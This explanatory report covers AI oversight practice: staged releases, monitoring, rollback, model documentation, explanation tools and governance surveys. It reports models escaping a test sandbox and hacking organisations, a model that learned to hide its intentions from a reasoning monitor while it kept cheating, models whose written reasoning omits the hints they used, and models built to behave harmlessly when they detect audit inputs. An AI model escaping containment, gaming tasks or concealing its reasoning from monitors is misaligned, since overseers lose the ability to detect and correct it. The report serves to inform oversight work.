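Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests, as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported. The models should have had no internet access, but a technical error gave them access in a few of 141,006 test runs, according to Yang (杨) in *AI安全警报！* ("AI security alert"). The earliest intrusion happened in April, and Anthropic found it only when it audited its tests in July. A simple precaution would be to have the software try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before every run, and cancel the run if the attempt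 succeeds.

### What IBM's breach figures can prove

The best-known statistics on access limits come from IBM's yearly survey of organisations that have suffered a data breach. Of the 602 organisations in the 2026 edition, about one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The corresponding figures a year earlier were 13% and 97%, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

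How much the 92% shows depends on how common such controls are. IBM also found that only 40% of organisations in its whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures use the same definition, about 111 of the 361 organisations without controls had an AI-related breach (31%), compared with about 10 of the 241 with controls (4%).

That large difference doesn't prove that the controls prevented breaches. Organisations with access controls probably also have more security staff and better software, and either could explain their lower rate. After a breach, managers may decide that their controls were not "proper" because an attacker got past them. The survey also covered only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach, so it has no data on those that avoided one. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the most common causes of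 AI-related breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Access controls on the model itself might not have stopped these. IBM, which sponsored and analysed the survey, also sells security products.

A randomised trial of access controls would be hard to arrange, since few firms would agree to go without them. But engineers can check the immediate effect of a narrow permission by trying the forbidden action and seeing whether the system blocks it.

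### The arithmetic of a staged release

In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens access only if measurements stay acceptable. Engineers call this first group a canary, after the birds miners carried to detect gas.

Suppose a system makes one million decisions a day and gets 1,000 of them (0.1%) wrong. A new version contains a fault that doubles the error rate. Releasing it to everyone would cause 1,000 extra errors a day, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause 10.

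The team still has to notice the 10 extra errors. The 1% group receives 10,000 decisions a day. The old version would get about 10 of them wrong, and the faulty one about 20. If errors are rare and independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is roughly the square root of its average. For an average of 10 that is 3.2, so a count of 20 is about three standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a count that high on only about one day in 290.

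A release to 0.1% of users would expose fewer people, but the fault would raise the expected number of errors in a day's 1,000 decisions only from one to two. A version without the fault would still produce two or more errors on 26% of days, so the team couldn't tell the fault from chance.

| Share of users | Decisions a day | Extra errors a day | Errors expected: old version, faulty version | Rise in standard deviations |
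|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 10, 20 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 100, 200 | 10 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000, 2,000 | 32 |

The number of extra errors grows in proportion to the size of the group exposed to the fault, but the signal grows only with the square root of that size. A group ten times as large has ten times as many extra errors, but the fault is only about three times as clear.

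The team also has to choose how many errors should trigger the alarm. If the threshold is 20, the alarm will miss the fault on nearly half of days, because a version that averages 20 errors often produces fewer. A threshold of 16 would catch the fault on 84% of days, but a sound version would then set off the alarm on about 5% of days.

A team can also collect more data by running a small release for longer. A 0.1% release takes ten days to reach 10,000 decisions, while a full release takes under 15 minutes. Either way, the fault has caused about 10 extra errors by then, so starting small would not reduce harm if the team could spot and reverse the fault immediately. Starting small helps because people take time to notice a problem and act. If that takes three hours, the fault causes about 125 extra errors in a full release and one or two in a 1% release. If it takes a month, the figures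 are 30,000 and 300. Teams should therefore expand releases slowly when errors are hard to see or impossible to reverse.

### Staged release in practice

Engineers want to catch a bad release quickly, but checking the data repeatedly creates false alarms. Applying the usual 5% significance test ten times as data accumulates gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies them to small first releases at internet companies such as Netflix, where some faults appear only under real workloads. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) combines them with releases in stages, each larger than the last.

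At Meta, the software usually compares machines running the new version with similar machines still running the old one. A surge in traffic affects both groups, so it is less likely to look like a fault. Teams can skip some checks in the smallest groups, which produce too little data to judge. KL and colleagues say the system prevents a significant number of serious incidents each year that earlier tests missed. Meta has no comparison group of services without the system, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

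Caution also has a drawback when the version already in use is failing. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) simulated ways of keeping a model accurate on 13 streams of data, five of which they had altered to include known changes or faults. Their own system put every retrained model through a two-stage trial before full use. They scored each approach by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its interventions. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because the trial kept an outdated model in use for longer. But the score counted all wrong predictions equally, so it gave no special weight to the rare disastrous update that a trial might stop.

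Before its November 2025 outage, Cloudflare released new software in stages but sent some data files and settings to its whole network at once. Less than three weeks after that outage, a settings change caused another, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). By spring 2026, the company had built a tool that releases such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if measurements worsen. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

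### Watching each group of users

An overall error rate can hide a serious fault in one group. Suppose 5% of the million daily decisions concern people over 75, and a fault doubles the error rate only for them. After full release, total errors rise only from 1,000 to 1,050 a day, which is within ordinary variation. If the team counts the over-75s separately, it sees their errors rise from 50 to 100, about seven standard deviations above normal. But during a 1% release, the group would receive only 500 decisions a day, and its expected errors would rise from one every two days to one a day, so the team would have to keep monitoring the group after the release reached everyone.

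Watching more groups means more false alarms. If each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a given day, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Teams can set a stricter limit for each group, or require a second day's data before they act.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that looked minor on average. In August 2025 the company's software began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the model gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change it reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

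Two more faults appeared later that month. Anthropic had run its usual tests and released changes to small groups first, but the tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints eventually led Anthropic to investigate, and it said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

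Many organisations also can't tell straight away whether a decision was wrong. A lender discovers a bad loan only when the borrower misses payments, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore separate measurements that need the outcome from those that need only the inputs, which are available immediately. While a lender waits for outcomes, it can track applicants' reported incomes and the refusal rate in each age group.

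Automatic monitoring can cover far more activity than people could read. By March 2026, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent sessions over five months. IT Brief Australia reported that the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some they had not. That is encouraging, but it doesn't account for problems that both the employees and the monitor missed. The monitor also reviewed actions after they happened, which would be too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

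### Alarms that people ignore

An alarm can alert engineers to a problem without identifying its cause. During Cloudflare's November outage, an automatic test detected the problem three minutes after customers began to see errors. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time. Two hours passed before they focused on restoring the old file.

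False alarms are a longer-term danger. At Meta, engineers stopped investigating checks that often fired without good reason, and each false alarm also held up a release. Once-reliable checks became unreliable as the services they covered changed. Meta began measuring how often each check was right and built a tool that lets engineers try a revised check on the past 30 days of data before using it. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and broadly confirmed the figure. A check that never fires has no false positives, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the checks still catch real faults.

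Most service owners at Meta never changed their default checks, so improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks. KL and colleagues also found that documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours fixed more poor checks than several quarters of work on dashboards.

### Dashboards and control panels

A dashboard lets a manager follow a live system's effects. Caetano and colleagues noted in 2022 that many dashboard products were available, but that they usually showed only technical measures such as accuracy by default. The organisation has to decide which effects on people matter and how to measure them. For instance, a lender's dashboard can show refusal rates by age only if the lender records applicants' ages.

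A control panel also lets the manager change the system. Suppose a lender wants to balance profit against the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants. Developers can tell the software to maximise

*profit* − *w* × *gap*,

where profit is in millions of pounds, the gap is in percentage points and *w* is the weight on fairness. Few managers could say what *w* should be, so the panel shows them the expected results of several values instead.

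| Option | Yearly profit | Gap in approval rates | Setting for *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10.0 million | 12 points | 0 |
| B | £9.8 million | 5 points | 0.1 |
| C | £9.1 million | 1 point | 0.5 |

If the manager picks option B, the software sets *w* to 0.1. Option B then scores 9.8 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.3, compared with 8.8 for A and 9.0 for C. The manager has given up £200,000 a year to cut the gap by seven points, and the organisation can record that decision and ask the manager to defend it.

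The control panel can offer only the trade-offs that someone has measured, and its forecasts may be wrong if applicants change. A manager whose bonus depends on profit may also choose option A every time. In 2022, control panels were far less established than dashboards. Caetano and colleagues pointed to an open-source prototype from their own institute and said work on ready-made software was at an early stage. Meta's experience with defaults suggests that busy managers may not adjust such a panel often, so the starting setting would need as much care as the controls.

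### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback is quickest when nobody has to work out the cause first. If a health check fails during a release at Meta, most systems return to the previous version automatically, while some pause and alert an engineer.

When engineers restore an earlier version of a model, it has to work with the current data. Suppose a lender's old model takes yearly income and the new one takes monthly income. If engineers restore the old model but leave the new data in place, it will treat someone who earns £36,000 a year as earning £3,000 a year. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore recommends recording everything a model depends on and rolling it all back together.

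Rollback also works only if the new version caused the problem. A model's error rate can rise because an update was faulty, the world has changed or the incoming data is corrupt. Rollback is appropriate for a faulty update and retraining for a changed world, but retraining on corrupt data teaches the model the errors in that data. An alarm that measures only errors may not distinguish between these causes. Sadeghian and colleagues designed a system to choose between retraining, alerting staff and rolling back. It performed better than three simpler policies on four data streams when retraining was expensive, but only within a limited range of costs. In their main test with corrupted data, the system rolled back but scored worse than policies that simply retrained.

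Someone must also be able to reach the controls in an emergency. Cloudflare's engineers relied on the company's own products to log in to their systems, so a large outage could lock them out of the tools they needed to end it. The company has since built backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes a means of deactivating a misbehaving system among its high-priority steps, and calls for organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for using it.

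Teams should practise restoring backups too, and keep them out of reach of whatever might destroy the original.

Switching back to an earlier version doesn't help people whom the faulty one has already harmed. If a new lending model wrongly refused some applicants, staff still have to find them and decide their cases again. They can do this only if the system recorded which version made each decision.

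## Do documentation and explanations help people supervise an AI system?

Version records help staff repair a failure, but managers also need written information to notice one. Documentation might show a lending manager that nobody tested a model on pensioners, and an explanation might show a loan officer that an applicant scored badly because of a missed payment. Neither changes a decision by itself, so their value depends on whether readers notice problems they would otherwise miss.

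Caetano and colleagues illustrate the monitoring gap with NarxCare, software that American hospitals and pharmacies use to spot patients who may be hiding an opioid addiction. Its maker does not clearly disclose the data or method behind the scores. According to a press report they cite, buying medicine for a chronically ill pet may affect the owner's score. Cancer patients have good reason to see several specialists, but a doctor can't tell whether the software takes that into account, and so can't judge whether to trust a warning about such a patient.

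### Four documents for one credit model

A central register lists every AI system in an organisation, with its objectives, limits and main design decisions. Caetano and colleagues want all the staff involved to be able to read it.

A datasheet describes a data set. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists the seven areas a datasheet covers: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

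A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019, describes a trained model's intended uses, limits and accuracy for different groups of people. A supplier's factsheet covers an AI service that other organisations may buy, including how the supplier tested it and when it last updated the model. A lender might have these entries for one credit-scoring system:

| Document | Author | Sample entry |
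|---|---|---|
| Central register | Risk team | Loan Default Model 3.2. Estimates the chance that a personal-loan applicant will default within two years. Accountable person: head of consumer lending. Constraint: in tests, the model may wrongly rate at most 12% of good payers in any age group as too risky. Next review: September |
| Datasheet | Data engineers | 84,000 loans from 2019 to 2024. No refused applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Borrowers over 70: 2% |
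| Model card | Developers | For personal loans up to £15,000, not mortgages or business loans. Good payers wrongly rated as too risky: 8% overall, 17% of those over 70 |
| Factsheet | Supplier of the software that reads income documents | Test data: payslips and tax returns, but no pension statements. Last update: May 2025 |

If pensioners complain about loan refusals, the manager can see from the model card that the error rate for people over 70 is about twice the average. The datasheet shows one possible cause, a shortage of older borrowers in the training data, and the factsheet shows another, misread pension statements. The register lists the limit the model has exceeded and the person who must act.

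### Do engineers notice more with a datasheet?

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes an experiment on datasheets that also appeared as a separate paper in 2021. Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a facial-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. They all saw 171 sample photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% white people. Boyd gave 11 randomly chosen engineers a datasheet and asked all 23 to think aloud for about 25 minutes.

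Ten of the 11 engineers given a datasheet opened it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 engineers who had no datasheet. One engineer dismissed several of the datasheet's answers as irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 22% of such experiments. Boyd openly stated in the datasheet that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source, and a data set's creators may be less frank. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias in policing was already on many people's minds.

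Engineers who noticed a problem did not always think of a good remedy. Two considered darkening photographs of white people to make the data look more diverse, although one soon doubted the idea because facial features differ too. Boyd asked all 23 participants directly about ethical and legal issues, and all but one had named at least one issue by the end of the interview. A colleague who asks about such issues may therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does.

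### What published model cards leave out

Real documents are often much less detailed than Boyd's. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one technology company, who often struggled to provide the information that someone unfamiliar with their data would need.

The largest counts come from Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards from October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The software found information on technical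 limitations for 17% of them and a safety risk assessment for 10%.

The two counts differ in samples and methods, but there is no sign that developers became more open about limitations between them. Erfan and colleagues also found no statement of intended use for any model. The extraction software was probably at fault, because Liang and colleagues had found many cards with a section on uses.

Nearly all of the most popular models have a model card, but the cards vary in content. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 included some safety information, but this was often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. A buyer can't test such a warning because it doesn't specify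 which inputs lead to harmful content or how often. The amount of safety information depended much more on the developer than on the number of downloads.

Model documentation also often omits advice on when not to use the model. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found such advice for only 32% of models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of a later sample of 100 model cards covered unsuitable uses, but that developers rarely described safety tests, bias or limitations in depth.

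Writing down what is already known about a model takes little time, but finding out how often it fails for people over 70, for example, takes longer because someone has to run the test. A Hugging Face employee working with Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This suggests that users value documentation, but the researchers did not measure whether people used the models more safely.

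Buyers of general-purpose models depend on large developers to disclose such results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because both the questions and the list of companies had changed. IBM's score of 95 shows that much fuller disclosure is possible. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, although such overlap makes a model look better than it is.

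### What SHAP and LIME compute

Documentation describes a model in general, while explanation tools mainly explain individual decisions. Two of the best-known tools, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), can work without access to a model's inner rules by feeding it altered inputs and measuring how its output changes.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for a typical applicant and 24% for Maria, who has missed a payment and recently changed jobs. The prediction is 16% with only her missed payment filled in and typical values for everything else, and 12% with only her new job filled in. The amount each fact adds depends on which is filled in first, so SHAP averages that amount over the possible orders.

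| Order | Missed payment adds | New job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 6 points | 8 points |
| New job first | 12 points | 2 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 9 points | 5 points |

The two values add up to 14 points, which is the whole difference between Maria and the typical applicant. Two facts can be ordered in two ways, but 20 facts can be ordered in more than two billion billion, so the software uses shortcuts and samples. It may also fill in missing facts with other applicants' values, which can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

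LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Maria's application and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The formula might show that each extra £1,000 of income would lower Maria's predicted risk by half a point. The formula could be quite wrong for someone much richer, and a second run with new random copies may give different numbers.

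Both tools describe how the model behaves, which may not match what happens in the world. Maria's new job adds five points to her score, but that does not prove that changing jobs makes people default. The tools also do not check whether developers chose the right target. For the health-risk score that passed over Black patients, SHAP could have correctly shown which details lowered a patient's predicted cost without revealing that cost was a poor measure of need.

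A dishonest supplier can also fool explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial inputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real records but followed harmless rules when they detected those inputs. An auditor should therefore compare outcomes between groups as well as read explanations.

### Over-trust and the misuse of fairness toolkits

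Readers can misunderstand even an accurate explanation. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. The tools were SHAP and a type of model simple enough for its rules to be shown as charts. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced some high earners' ages with the average, 38, which produced a false spike in predicted income at that age. Some participants accepted the spike because the chart showed it.

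Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, yet many trusted them, sometimes enough to consider a faulty model ready for use. Data scientists should understand such charts better than most readers, so a loan officer with an hour's training may well do worse.

Fairness toolkits can create similar false confidence. These software packages compute measures such as the gap in approval rates between two groups, and can adjust a model to narrow that gap. Agathe Balayn and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and studied how they approached the task. The toolkits could alert practitioners to unfairness, but could also lead them to focus on the measures provided and overlook other harms.

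Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly use toolkits and documentation, but these often don't suit the product or how its team works. For instance, a toolkit that compared how accurately the health-risk score predicted costs for Black and white patients would have revealed few problems.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most direct experiments give some people an AI system's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own, and by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

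The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps often marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but this did not reliably alert clinicians to the bias.

A persuasive explanation can make good advice more useful without protecting people from bad advice. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) asked 220 doctors to read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time if the system highlighted part of the image and 85.3% if it showed similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The study had no group without explanations, but neither kind of explanation stopped most doctors from following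 bad advice. Reviewers in other experiments also approved too readily.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no significant benefit from explanations on average. But in maze experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. A loan officer can easily check an explanation such as "reported income: £300 a month" against a payslip, but "card transactions: +9 points" gives the officer nothing to check.

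Short trials may also miss changes in how people use a system. A loan officer might study the first ten explanations carefully and barely glance at the next 500. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose introducing and withdrawing the advice at different times for different people. A lender could do the same with explanations to learn whether any benefit fades and whether officers judge applications less well once the explanations are withdrawn.

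### When a language model gives its own reasons

SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, suit a credit model with 20 inputs better than a chatbot that reads 2,000 words and writes 500. Software can estimate how much each word of a prompt influenced each word of the answer, but thousands of these estimates would not help a manager understand why the chatbot refused a refund.

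A language model can explain its answer in words that are easy to read, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

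The mismatch matters more when the real influence is improper. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave models test questions that included hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Similarly, an applicant's surname could influence a lending assistant whose written reasons mentioned only income. Both models date from early 2025, but the people who spoke to Axios in November 2026 described similar problems in the most advanced models.

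Written reasoning is still worth monitoring. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that monitoring a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than monitoring only its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Staff should therefore investigate suspicious reasoning but not treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong.

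Staff can get stronger evidence by repeating a request many times with one detail changed, such as the surname, and comparing the answers. For agents, they can check a log of every action, kept by separate software. Such a log would show which token PocketOS's agent used and what request it sent, regardless of what the agent later wrote in its "confession".

A developer's model card for a general-purpose model can't include the error rate for every use. A bank that builds a lending assistant on such a model therefore needs its own record of the model version, the bank's instructions, the tools the assistant can use and the results of tests on loan applications.

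### Which readers gain from which document

Engineers who reuse other people's data benefit most from datasheets, because they can still correct or replace the data before training a model. Buyers need model cards and factsheets that include results from tests they can repeat on their own cases.

The accountable manager needs a short register entry with a limit and the next review date, and perhaps a dashboard that shows whether the live system stays within that limit. Auditors need the full technical record for each version. Caetano and colleagues accept that these records can become extremely technical, and suggest that managers ask for a summary rather than discourage the detail.

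Loan officers benefit most from reasons they can check against a document they have. Applicants need to see the main factors behind a decision and the data it used. New Zealand's government has committed to explaining clearly to the wider public when algorithms inform its decisions. Caetano and colleagues caution that public disclosure can expose private information or help people cheat the system, so an organisation may have to publish less than it gives its auditors.

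An out-of-date entry can mislead all of these readers. An organisation can prevent some outdated entries by having its release software reject a new version until developers have updated the model card. Software can also fill in routine facts. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools appeared to have added that section automatically to 542 of them. Tools could add error rates for each age group after every test in the same way, provided someone has decided which groups to measure.

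## How many firms have these safeguards, and do staff follow them?

Software that blocks a release when the model card is out of date helps only firms that have installed it and whose staff don't bypass it. A bank's annual report might describe the board's oversight of AI, while its chief risk officer says in a survey that every new model goes through a review, and a developer tells a researcher that her team skipped the last two reviews to meet a deadline. All three accounts could be accurate. Published documents, executives' answers and staff's accounts measure different things, so a figure from one can't substitute for a figure from another.

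### What the largest companies publish

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest count of public statements. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Most of the team work at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The researchers searched each company's website, retrieved its latest annual report and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. A language model sorted 13,999 search results, and a person chose the final 539 documents. Software extracted the passages that contained any of 165 search terms. A language model then labelled each passage with whichever of 24 AI risks the company acknowledged in it, and a person checked the result for every company and risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with human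 coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another. The researchers also invited companies to submit corrections, and 16 replied.

Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one AI risk. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 38% did (95% confidence interval 30% to 46%). The table shows 12 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | 100 largest | 1,000 largest (estimate) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
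| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 12.4–24.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 10.3–21.9% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 6.2–15.8% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 6.6–16.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | 5.8–15.4% |
| Decisions nobody can explain | 19% | 7.3% | 3.3–11.3% |
| Unreliable performance | 18% | 3.6% | 2.0–8.1% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 4.3–13.3% |
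| Security flaws in AI systems | 15% | 2.4% | 1.5–6.4% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 0.6–5.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 0.4–3.1% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human aims) | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2–2.9% |

The figures for the 100 largest companies have no sampling error, because the researchers examined all of them. The estimates for the 1,000 largest also rely on a random sample of 100 from the other 900, so each sampled company counts nine times. The published percentages imply that 16 of the sampled companies acknowledged discrimination as a risk. Including the 41 among the 100 largest gives 41 + 16 × 9 = 185 companies in 1,000. Only one sampled company acknowledged security flaws, and if the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 1.5% instead of 2.4%. The ranking of the common risks is therefore only roughly right, and the rarer risks are too close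 together to rank.

None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, or that developers racing each other could become careless about safety. Yet 272 experts the team had surveyed earlier rated both among the most severe risks up to 2030. Companies in industries more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it, but even those in industries the experts rated "extremely vulnerable" failed to mention it 77% of the time.

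Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some action to reduce AI risks, including at least three that acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues wanted to link each action to a risk, but companies rarely gave enough detail, so it is not yet possible to tell from public documents how many firms are acting on discrimination, for example.

How much a company writes about its risks may not reflect how well it manages them. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose models in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two acknowledged the risk of misalignment. The second figure may be too low, because the study left out model cards. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because the sample covered only listed companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

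Large companies are at least writing more about who is responsible for AI. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, found that 48% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, named AI as a focus of board oversight in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### What executives tell surveys

Surveys of executives give much higher figures for formal governance. EY (2026) announced a survey of senior AI executives in September 2026, saying that controls were "not keeping pace" with the technology. Of the 202 decision-makers surveyed, all at American public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). But 47% knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging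 staff to bypass governance*).

Even if the 202 respondents were a perfectly random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 54%. The question also doesn't measure how often bypassing happens, so a company that skipped one review in 500 counts the same as one that skipped them all. The figure would be too low if some executives never heard about skipped reviews. Still, the result shows that knowing a company has a policy gives an outsider little evidence about whether staff follow it.

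The share of firms with an AI policy varies widely between surveys. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports that only 31% of organisations in a European survey by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, had a formal, comprehensive one. EY surveyed large American companies, and a short policy might satisfy its question but not ISACA's. Many of the executives in these surveys also work at companies that use AI unusually heavily. In one of EY's 2025 surveys, 72% said they had "integrated and scaled AI" in most or all initiatives, whereas Saeri and colleagues cite US census figures showing that only 42% of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI at all by August 2026.

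Fewer firms seem ready to deal with a failure. BSI, the British standards body, polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries in February 2025 and again that August for its *Trust in AI* (2025). It found that 32% of businesses had a process for recording problems with AI and 30% formally assessed its vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief UK. The share of businesses that included AI risks in their wider compliance work fell from 60% to 49% between the two polls. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* reported that only 29% of businesses had a process for managing AI incidents.

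In 2026, ISACA asked digital trust professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. 59% didn't know, and 21% said within half an hour. The organisations of those who didn't know may still have a procedure, but staff who have to look for it first will lose time in an emergency.

Agents widen the gap. In an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% said their organisation let agents make or approve important business decisions, but only 6% said it could monitor most or all of its agents, detect their failures and recover from them (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). In another survey, 87% of 3,600 decision-makers pointed to a gap in how their organisation approves and controls AI (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026).

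An organisation may not know about all of its AI projects. *The Velocity Paradox* cites an EY poll of 500 American technology leaders, in which 52% of AI projects started by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. That figure is probably rough, because leaders are least likely to know about projects that were never submitted to them for approval.

### How a sponsor's interest can shape a survey

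Most of these surveys come from organisations that sell help with the problems they report. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises services to strengthen AI accountability. The leader of EY's work on AI technology risk in the Americas co-wrote its article on the September survey, Jackson and McLain (2026), *AI governance has entered its next phase*. BSI published an AI management standard in late 2023 and certifies firms that meet it. BSI's *Businesses ‘sleepwalking’ into AI governance crisis as confidence outpaces preparedness*, which announced its 2025 survey, ends with an offer of support.

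This can influence what a sponsor chooses to measure, though it doesn't make the figures false. EY (2025) reported in June that only a third of companies had the protocols to meet every part of its own responsible AI framework. A company with sound controls could fall short because it arranges them differently. A certifier has reason to ask whether a firm has documented processes, because it can inspect those, and less reason to ask whether firms without them do any worse.

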